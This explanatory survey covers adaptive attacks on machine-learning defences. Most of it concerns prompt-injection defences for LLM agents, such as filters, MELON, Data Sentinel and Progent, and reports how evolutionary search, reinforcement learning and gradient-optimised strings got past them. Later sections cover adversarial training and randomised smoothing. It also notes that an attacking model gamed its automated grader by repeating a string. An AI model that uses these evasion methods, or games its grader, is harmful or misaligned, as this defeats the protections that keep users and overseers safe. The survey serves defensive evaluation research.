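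- **Evolutionary search** had a language model rewrite earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries. A second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because a plain yes or no would have given the search no sign of progress.
- **Human attackers** wrote and refined their own texts in a contest.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted and which is untrusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a test environment where agents handle simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95%. The third defence, RPO, adds an instruction tuned against known jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning got past it 98% of the time and gradient search 96%.

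Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attack had a reported success rate of 2% against one of them, MetaSecAlign, while the evolutionary search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Nasr and colleagues compare this kind of training with training image classifiers on fixed or weak attacks, which also fails against adaptive attacks.

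Four of the defences are filter models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's language model, the evolutionary search got past three of them (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor) at least 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. The search had access to each filter's score and decision.

The last two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a hidden test. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the input, and flags the input as an attack if the model doesn't repeat the word. An attack using reinforcement learning evaded this check in every case. The attack also made the main model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

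The results differed greatly between language models. The 1% for spotlighting came from combining it with MetaSecAlign. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed attack, which succeeded 28% of the time with it and 30% without. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so a developer using it to test a defence would have measured 0% even if the defence did nothing. The evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-5 Mini without a defence, 69% with sandwiching and 47% with spotlighting, so the figure of over 95% doesn't apply to every model.

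### What knowledge of a defence adds

MELON runs the agent twice, and the second time it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the call as coming from instructions in the data. An attacker who doesn't know about the second run has no reason to make the two runs differ.

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with and without this knowledge, using Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's language model.

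| Attack on MELON | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed attack text | 23% |
| Search without knowledge of the defence | 76% |
| Search with full knowledge of the defence | 95% |

With full knowledge of the defence, the search quickly found texts that triggered the harmful action in the first run but not in the second. This raised the attacker's success rate from 76% to 95%. The larger gain, from 23% to 76%, came from searching against the defended agent without knowing how the defence worked. Keeping MELON's design secret would therefore have given limited protection against an attacker who could make many queries. The 19-point gain from full knowledge is a rough estimate, because it comes from one language model and the search's results vary a lot from run to run.

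### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, they tried to make an agent take a particular action. They could watch its reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers didn't tell them which defences were in use. The contestants beat every challenge, and their successful attacks included 265 against spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

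The contestants and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while the contestants collectively succeeded on all of them. The search therefore missed working attacks in nearly a third of the cases.

The comparison favours the contestants, because only one of them had to succeed on each case, while the automated search ran once. Most of their submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, between 0% and 2.4% worked, depending on the language model. But as with resent spam, a low chance per attempt adds up over many attempts. Only three people tried all 29 cases. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

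### Blocked work, large budgets and faulty graders

A filter that stops attacks may also stop the agent from completing the user's tasks. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed. The median query counts cover only successful attacks.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries | Tasks completed |
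|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard resisted the search best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many tasks as without a defence. Even a low false-alarm rate can cause a drop this large when a task involves many documents. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, an agent that reads 20 of them has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Nasr and colleagues question whether the filters would still resist attacks at all if their thresholds were set to give an acceptable false-alarm rate.

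They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, and PIGuard did cut the fixed attack's success from 30% to zero. Filters built for one kind of text may do less well on another. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid prepared attacks in the files and program output that coding agents read. On cases chosen because attacks often succeeded, the success rate was 58% without a defence, about 44% with filters designed for chat, and 14% with stronger instructions in the prompt. Instructions may be less effective against an adaptive attacker, since the adaptive search got past both prompting defences on Gemini more often than it got past PIGuard.

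The success rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because the researchers used each defence's original test and the attack they expected to work best against it. The rates also depend on budgets that a casual attacker might not have. Even so, for every defence in the table, half of the successful searches on Gemini needed no more than 46 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

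Automated scoring caused another problem. In the attack on StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. This exploited a known tendency of language models and revealed little about the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand. Attackers can similarly fool the graders that detect harmful answers. The contest also needed human judges to settle appeals when AgentDojo's automatic check was wrong.

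### Eight defences with white-box access

Gradient search on text can work when the attacker has the weights of a small model. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (*Findings* of NAACL 2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six of them on one built on Llama 3 8B. Using 100 cases and full access to the agents and defences, they got past each defence more than half the time.

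Their attacks added a string to the planted instructions and adjusted it to minimise

−log P(the agent starts to call the attacker's tool | everything the agent has read)

When a defence used a detector, the attack's objective also included evading it. One detector caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

With no defence or added string, the planted instructions succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. The adaptive attacks also exceeded these rates, so part of their success came from the optimised string rather than from adapting it to the defence. For two defences, Zhan and colleagues separated the two effects by also testing strings optimised against an undefended agent.

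One of these defences measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text surprising:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. GCG tends to produce gibberish with a high perplexity, so Zhan and colleagues switched to a method that also favours readable text. The other defence paraphrases the input to break up the optimised string. They attacked it by adding a second string that made the paraphrasing model restore the first.

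| Defence | Agent | String made for an undefended agent | String adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama | 8% | 54% |

Adapting the string therefore added between 26 and 52 percentage points. The experiment tested only small models and one defence at a time, and did not measure how much the defences interfered with normal use. The objective covered only the agent's first action. In attacks that read private data and then sent it out, the strings did little to help with the second step, so an objective that covered both steps might do better.

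### One attempt or fifteen

The attacks on MELON showed how much an attacker can learn from the defended system's responses. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark from the ICML 2026 conference, measured this effect on newer language models. In each of its 21 scenarios, one model has a task and a rule to follow, such as protecting a password, and another model tries to make it break the rule. The attacker remembers earlier attempts and responses, while the defender starts fresh each time.

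Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether.

| Defending model | Broken on the first attempt | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Repetition alone could explain much of Gemini's rise, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. To test this, Jain and colleagues compared attackers with and without a memory of earlier attempts on three of the scenarios, allowing each up to 15 attempts. The attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests and those without it won none, so on these scenarios the gain came from learning from the responses.

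The researchers also saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed each one three times against all three models. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had beaten before, but in only 12% against the other two. Stored attacks are therefore a weak test of a new model, as they are of a new image classifier.

The number of successes was still rising after 15 attempts, so a longer test would probably have found more. The attacking models also refused to try some approaches. But the defending models had only instructions to protect them, so the results don't show how well a separate filter would have done.

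### Checking actions instead of text

Some newer defences let the agent read anything but restrict what it can do. Before each tool call, a program checks the name of the tool and details such as the recipient of a payment. An attacker who persuades the language model to misbehave still has to get the action past this check. Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because in most of their scenarios their attacks could not have changed the plan.

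Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, a defence that checks an agent's actions, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. A language model writes Progent's rules from the user's request and may loosen them as the agent reads more. The adaptive attack targeted this step by presenting the harmful action as a necessary part of the task. The table gives averages over three runs on AgentDojo with an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

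| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack did worse on average than the standard one, which suggests that the search for attacks was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the adaptive attack's gentler wording persuaded the agent less often. Taking the more successful attack for each application raises the average success rate to 4.8%, still far below 25.8%.

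The test used one handwritten attack, with no optimisation, and only eight user tasks per application. The office tasks don't show whether Progent stops attacks, because the agent ignored the planted instructions even without a defence. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and its authors work for a company that develops similar defences. With Progent, the agent completed about 26% of tasks under attack, down from 45% without it, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

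*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a broader test. It used a language model to improve prompt injections over six rounds. The model received each version's success rate but no information about which defence was in place. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's language model, this raised the success rate from 0% to 28% against PIGuard and from 13% to 33% against another filter, DataFilter. It had much less effect on defences that restrict the agent's actions. The success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which uses a language model for some of its checks, and reached 7.7% against Progent, which was no real improvement on the fixed attack.

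The difference was largest when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. PIGuard let through 54% of attacks on such tasks, but only 17% when the user had specified the whole action. An attacker can make a harmful item look like any other entry on the list, which gives a text filter little to detect. Progent and DRIFT often limited the agent to reading during these tasks, so the harmful action failed however the attacker worded it.

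Legitimate actions can fail for the same reason. In tests without attacks, DRIFT cut the share of tasks completed by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini, and Progent cut the share by up to 7 points. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, was the most effective defence overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five language models. An attacker who had read the defence's code might do better than Ma and colleagues' attacker, who never knew the defence.

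The details of the check also matter. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) ran 33 harmful tool calls through four checking programs. Many of the calls disguised a forbidden detail, for example by adding an extra recipient to a permitted list.

| What the program checks | Harmful calls allowed |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool is on a permitted list | 27 of 33 |
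| The tool and its details, with simple rules | 18 of 33 |
| The tool and its details, with stricter rules | 6 of 33 |
| Whether the call fits the user's particular task | 1 of 33 |

The paper's success rates for adaptive attackers come from a simulation with assumed behaviour. Its experiments with real language models used only fixed attacks, and in these the strictest program let through 1.3% of attacks on one model and 7.7% on another. In the simulation, the attacks that still succeeded used permitted actions for harmful ends, such as writing a false report to a file the agent was allowed to edit. Stricter checks on tool calls can't stop these attacks, because the call is legitimate and only its content is false.

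## Choosing defences that hold when the attacker has read them

Most of the defences described so far lost much of their claimed robustness once someone attacked them properly. Among image classifiers, the main exception is adversarial training, in which developers attack a network throughout its training so that it learns to resist. Athalye and colleagues included an adversarially trained network in their 2018 case study of nine defences, and could not push its accuracy below what its developers had claimed.

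### Adversarial training as a game

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to lower its average loss, L, which is high when the network gives wrong answers. Mądry and colleagues instead look for the weights that solve

min over θ of [average over examples (x, y) of (max over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y))]

The inner maximum is an attack on a network whose weights are already fixed. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses those weights knowing that the attack will follow, and so trains against an attacker who moves second.

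For CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, training works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of labelled images.
2. Change each image at random within the budget.
3. Attack the current network with seven PGD steps of size 2, starting from the changed images.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting adversarial images.
5. Take the next batch and make new attacks against the new weights.

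Step 4 treats the adversarial images as fixed, although different weights would have led to different images. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on adversarial images still fell steadily during training. The main practical drawback is that training takes roughly eight times as much computation, because each of the seven PGD steps adds a forward and backward pass through the network to the one that ordinary training needs.

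Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs using two measurements. Measurement A is +1 for 90% of cats and 10% of dogs, and −1 for the rest. Measurement B is +0.1 for every cat and −0.1 for every dog. The attacker can move each measurement by up to 0.3.

| Measurement the classifier uses | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
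|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% |
| B | 100% | 0% |

Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies more on B, while adversarial training produces one that relies more on A. No classifier can score 100% on unaltered examples and also resist this attacker, because a small change to B gives a typical cat exactly the same measurements as one of the unusual dogs.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Small networks did much worse, and some gave every image the same label when trained against PGD, although they could learn the ordinary task. Larger networks had a lower loss under attack, which fits the idea that separating the regions around images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves.

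### Why stored attacks teach less

Training on adversarial images isn't enough if the network learns to handle only the kind it was trained on. Mądry and colleagues made their training images with the single-step fast gradient sign method. With a large perturbation budget, the network learned to handle the narrow set of changes this method produces but had no resistance to PGD. With a small budget, single-step training worked reasonably well, because the loss is then often close to linear and one step finds nearly the same images as PGD.

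Cascade adversarial training, the other defence that survived the 2018 case study, relies partly on stored attacks. Its developers trained one network, made strong adversarial images against it and added them to the training data for a second network. While training the second network, they made new attacks only with single-step methods. At an L-infinity budget of 0.015 on a scale of 0 to 1, accuracy was 16% in their own tests, compared with more than 70% for Mądry and colleagues' method. Cascade training differs from that method in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using stored attacks. But the stored images were strong only against the first network, and as the second learned to resist them, the developers didn't add equally strong attacks on its new weak points.

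Adversarial training, which attacks the network during training, works only partly. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, so the network still misclassified more than half of the images under attack. Mądry and colleagues had themselves measured 50.0% with the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% with 20 steps. Even the leading RobustBench entry of August 2024 got more than a quarter of the images wrong under attack.

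The protection also weakens against changes outside those used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack's budget passed that value. Changing the distance measure can matter as much as changing the budget. Athalye and colleagues point to evidence that training only on L-infinity attacks gives limited protection under other distance measures. The MNIST network seemed to resist fairly large L2 changes, but that result came only from PGD attacks. A defender should choose training attacks that match the threat model, because a network trained to resist small colour changes may still fail on a rotated picture.

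### Certificates from randomised smoothing

A certificate gives a lower bound on a network's robustness that holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas a strong attack on an adversarially trained network gives only an upper bound. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to obtain a certificate for almost any image classifier. The defender classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer.

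Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Let p₁ be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and all the other labels together have a probability of 0.1, then

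R = (0.5 / 2) × [1.28 − (−1.28)] = 0.64

In the proof, the least robust classifier that would give these probabilities has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change of length r lowers the probability of the top label from p₁ to Φ[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r / σ], where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Length of the change | Lowest possible probability of the top label |
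|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.50 | 61% |
| 0.64 | 50% |

The top label keeps its majority until the change reaches 0.64. Every other classifier with the same starting probabilities does at least as well, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network works or what the attacker knows. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture change equally, a radius of 0.64 allows each to change by only about 3 on the 0 to 255 scale. The usual L-infinity budget allows every value to change by 8, which gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. Certifying that distance with the same noise would require the classifier to give the same label to about 99.975% of the noisy copies.

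Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender must estimate them. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to find a cautious lower limit on its probability. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius, and it abstains if the lower limit isn't above 50%. The number of copies limits the radius even when every copy gets the same label. With σ at 0.5, 100 unanimous copies can certify a radius of only about 0.75, while 100,000 can certify about 1.9. Certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on one graphics processor from that period. Classifying an ImageNet image with 100 copies, without certifying the result, took 0.15 seconds.

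The table gives the results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These figures date from 2019, when no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet pictures, and may not reflect the current limit. They still show that more noise allows larger certificates but makes the pictures harder to classify.

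### What a certificate leaves out

The certificate shows that a label stays the same within the radius, but the label may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every picture a cat has an unlimited radius. The certificate doesn't cover changes beyond the radius, and it doesn't show whether a change within the radius alters the meaning. One certified MNIST classifier kept its answer even when people saw the altered digit as a different one.

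The proof also describes an ideal vote over all possible noise, whereas the deployed classifier samples only some of it. An attacker can move an input to just inside the radius, where the two leading labels are almost tied, and make the classifier abstain most of the time. If the system accepts inputs when the classifier abstains, the attacker's input gets through. Sampling also leaves a small chance of a wrong answer on each attempt. If the defender caps that chance at 0.1%, the guarantee still allows up to a 63% chance of at least one wrong answer in 1,000 attempts.

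### What a robust detector would imply

The difference in difficulty between detecting an altered image in order to reject it and working out what it originally showed is smaller than it seems. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector that is robust at a distance ε could, given unlimited computing, build a classifier that is robust at ε / 2 and never rejects an input.

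A system with a detector counts as robust on an image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. The new classifier uses this system in two steps:

1. Run the system on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε / 2 for an input that it accepts, and return the label of that one.

Suppose ε is 8 and the attacker has moved an image by up to 4. The original image is then within 4 of the altered one, and the system accepts the original, so the search must find an accepted image. Any such image is at most 4 from the altered image, so it is at most 8 from the original. Since the system never gives a wrong label within 8 of the original, the label must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

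The search in the second step is far too slow for a real neural network, so the proof doesn't give a practical way to build a robust classifier. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does much worse on new ones. If Tramèr is right, a claim that a detector is robust at some distance is about as surprising as a claim that a classifier is equally robust at half that distance.

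Tramèr applied this comparison to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For example, Miller and others claimed 75% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 detector at an L2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. When a paper gave only separate error rates, Tramèr subtracted their sum from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to misclassify 5% of unaltered images, wrongly flag up to 20% of them and miss up to 19% of attacks. These rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a distance of 4, compared with 10% for the best known classifier at a distance of 2.

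Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which is the most likely explanation for such results. A reviewer can make the comparison in a few minutes, before anyone has designed an attack, by halving the detector's budget and looking up the best robust accuracy for a classifier at that distance. A budget of 8 for a detector, for instance, corresponds to 4 for a classifier. A modest claim can still be false, and the comparison doesn't refute an ambitious one, because the detector could be a real breakthrough or could benefit from computation in a way nobody has yet found.

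The proof also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε / 2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε / 2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Certified results fit this relationship closely. One certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, and a separately developed certified detector reached 37% at a budget of 8.

The argument applies only when the size of a change is measured with a true distance, so that two changes of size 4 never combine into one larger than 8. It doesn't apply directly to stickers placed on an object, which are usually measured by the area they cover. It also applies only to claims about every change within the budget, so it can't be used to test a claim that assumes the attacker's knowledge is limited.

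### Randomness and repeated attempts

Smoothing draws random noise so that it can take a vote. Other defences use randomness to keep the attacker from predicting the classifier's decision, like the secret coin in the two-filter example, which cut the spammer's success from 90% to 50%. If the filter makes a fresh draw for every copy of a message, however, a spammer who sends five copies gets at least one through with a probability of

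1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97

An attacker can submit the same input to a randomised classifier until it is misclassified, without improving the input or seeing a score. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who ask for something until their parents give in. If the classifier is right about an input with probability p on each independent draw, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ, which is lower than p unless p is 0 or 1.

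A randomised classifier can make a fresh random draw each time it receives an input, or make one draw and use it for every input. If 100 different messages each have a 50% chance of getting through, a single permanent draw lets about 50 through, and resending the others achieves nothing. With fresh draws, about 97 get through within five attempts.

Lucas and colleagues tested randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, using 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. As the number of attempts rose, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell below that of a version with permanent noise, even when each answer came from a vote of 100 copies. The test images were ordinary ones, so an attacker who first moved an image close to the decision boundary would probably gain more from repeated attempts.

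An attacker who knows the permanent noise can design an input for exactly that noise. To measure how much this helps the attacker, Lucas and colleagues ran PGD against both versions of three defences. For smoothing, the two versions had about the same robust accuracy once each vote used at least five copies. For a defence that adds noise and then moves the image slightly towards more typical ones, the two versions' results were almost identical.

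The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy pictures. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern, so randomness seemed to help. But alternating between two fixed patterns gave 83%, and using three matched the result with fresh noise. An attacker who knows all three patterns could look for one image that works against all of them, so the high accuracy with three may partly reflect a weak attack. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning step.

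Making the noise permanent also invalidates smoothing's certificate if the attacker knows the noise, because the proof depends on noise chosen independently of the input. A defender who uses this method to stop resending therefore loses the proof, even though the measured robustness hardly changes.

The case for randomness is stronger when failed attempts set the attacker back or the attacker has to learn from responses. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, randomised both the training and use of spam and network-intrusion classifiers, and reported that this improved even random forests, which already combine many partly random decision trees. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness hinders attacks that use queries, since the attacker can't easily tell whether a different answer came from the changed input or from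 a new random draw. A service that closes an account after one blocked attempt might therefore benefit from randomness, but an e-mail filter that accepts unlimited copies probably won't.

Randomness also makes testing harder, even when the tester averages over the draws. Lucas and colleagues recommend publishing a version without randomness alongside any randomised defence. A tester can then take a small slice of the region around an image, in one to six dimensions, search it point by point, and check whether PGD finds the same errors there. On an undefended network, PGD with 20 starts found every vulnerable image that any method had found. On k-winners-take-all, a deterministic defence that disrupts gradients, it found 91% with 20 starts and 63% with one.

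### A detector with secret bits

A secret that stays the same from one input to the next avoids the resending problem, since the same image always gets the same answer. Kaul, Babar and colleagues built an image detector of this kind in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026). It turns each pixel value into a whole number and rounds it to a neighbouring prime. One secret bit for each value determines whether to round down or up. For example, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. The detector uses 0.37 if the bit is 0 and 0.41 if it is 1.

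The detector then compares the image's neighbours in two spaces, one made from these rounded values and one from an ordinary neural network's features. An attack usually moves an image towards the wrong class in the network's features but doesn't move it the same way in the rounded values. A small classifier checks for this mismatch.

Against 13 fixed attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector distinguished altered from unaltered images with more than 95% accuracy in every case except Gaussian blur, where it scored 85.7%. Kaul and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew the design but not the bits. The attacker allowed for many possible values of the bits and tried to reduce the mismatch between the two spaces. Accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on three sets of small images, an error rate of 10% to 16%, compared with 2% to 5% on most fixed attacks.

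This is a better test than fixed attacks alone, and the detector kept most of its accuracy. But the result still depends on the secret, because it doesn't show how the detector would do against an attacker who had stolen the bits or worked them out from the detector's answers. It therefore doesn't establish whether the bits meet Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a key. A secret can also make no difference, as when an adaptive attack evaded Data Sentinel in every case despite its secret word.

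The word "provable" in the title is also easy to misread. The theorems show that attacks create a gap between the two spaces under certain assumptions about the network and the image's neighbours. They don't guarantee that the detector will catch every change within a budget, and the adaptive attacks narrowed the gap.

### Retraining after an attack

A defender who spots an attack can retrain the classifier, but how much this helps depends on how quickly the attacker can respond. Suppose it takes the attacker two days to adapt an attack to the current classifier, and the attack succeeds 10% of the time before it is adapted and 90% of the time afterwards.

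| Time between retrainings | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 67% |
| 3 days | 37% |
| 2 days | 10% |

If the filter is retrained weekly, an attacker who needs two days to adapt has a working attack for five days out of seven. Retraining every two days changes the filter just as the new attack is ready. An attacker who can adapt within an hour gets through nearly 90% of the time on any of these schedules.

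The 10% figure is optimistic if the new classifier resembles the old one. Mądry and colleagues made adversarial images on an independently trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network and tried them on the original. PGD cut the original's accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0% when aimed at it directly. PGD images made on the copy cut it to 64.2%, a drop about three-fifths as large. With the Carlini-Wagner objective, images made on the copy caused only about a fifth of the drop that the direct attack did. Retraining the same design from a new random start may stop some old attacks and leave others working well.

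Retraining a filter on attacks from last week's logs is worth doing because it can stop a spammer who keeps sending the same messages, but it gives little protection against someone who studies the new filter. Generating fresh attacks against each new version during training is more likely to help, but it takes much more computation.

A retrained defence also has to be tested again, because an attack adapted to the old weights isn't adapted to the new ones. Athalye and colleagues say that after any change to a defence, the attacker must know the new version. They compare the final adaptive attack to a model's final check on test data, which has to come after developers stop making changes. If developers patch a defence after each successful attack and then report that the same attack no longer works, they have tested it on a fixed set of attacks.

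A company that retrains its classifier every night can't commission a full adaptive test of each new version. It can instead treat the retraining procedure as the defence, have the tester attack several successive versions separately, and report the worst result along with how long each version stays in use.

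## Judging whether the full-knowledge assumption fits a deployed system

A company asked to pay for adaptive tests may wonder whether any real attacker would go to so much trouble. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised adversarial defences. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2018 about research on invisible changes to inputs. An attacker can often send random variations until one gets through.

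### Evidence from phishing and spam

In a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, which human experts had to sort. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that have been known for decades.

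This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weak evidence that nobody uses gradients. The sample contained only pages that scored close to the threshold. An attacker who optimised a page against the detector would aim well below that, so the experts would never see the page. The database has a similar gap, since it covers only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

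In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of queries leaves out much of the effort an attack takes.

A single model is also rarely the whole defence. Facebook's spam system has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block high-volume attacks, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. A spammer has to get past every layer and doesn't see the result immediately. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query. It argues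 that the most practical attacks on these detectors are changes to the traffic made without any knowledge of the model.

### What practitioners say about access

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both access the model itself and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported that outsiders had the access needed for a black-box attack.

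| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| No limit | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Most of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Few practitioners reported a query limit in that range, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with a higher limit or none, which were about 24% of the total. An attack that needs 50 queries would be possible on many more.

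The 4.1% is a poor estimate of the risk to a security filter. The survey covered AI projects of every kind, and only 13.7% of the participants worked in cybersecurity, so many of the models may have had no attacker. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities. They asked about access that organisations grant, not theft or leaks, and they acknowledge that the real exposure may be larger. An earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found that ordinary security threats, such as botnets and faulty access control, still seemed to worry practitioners more than attacks on the models.

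### Why secrecy may not last

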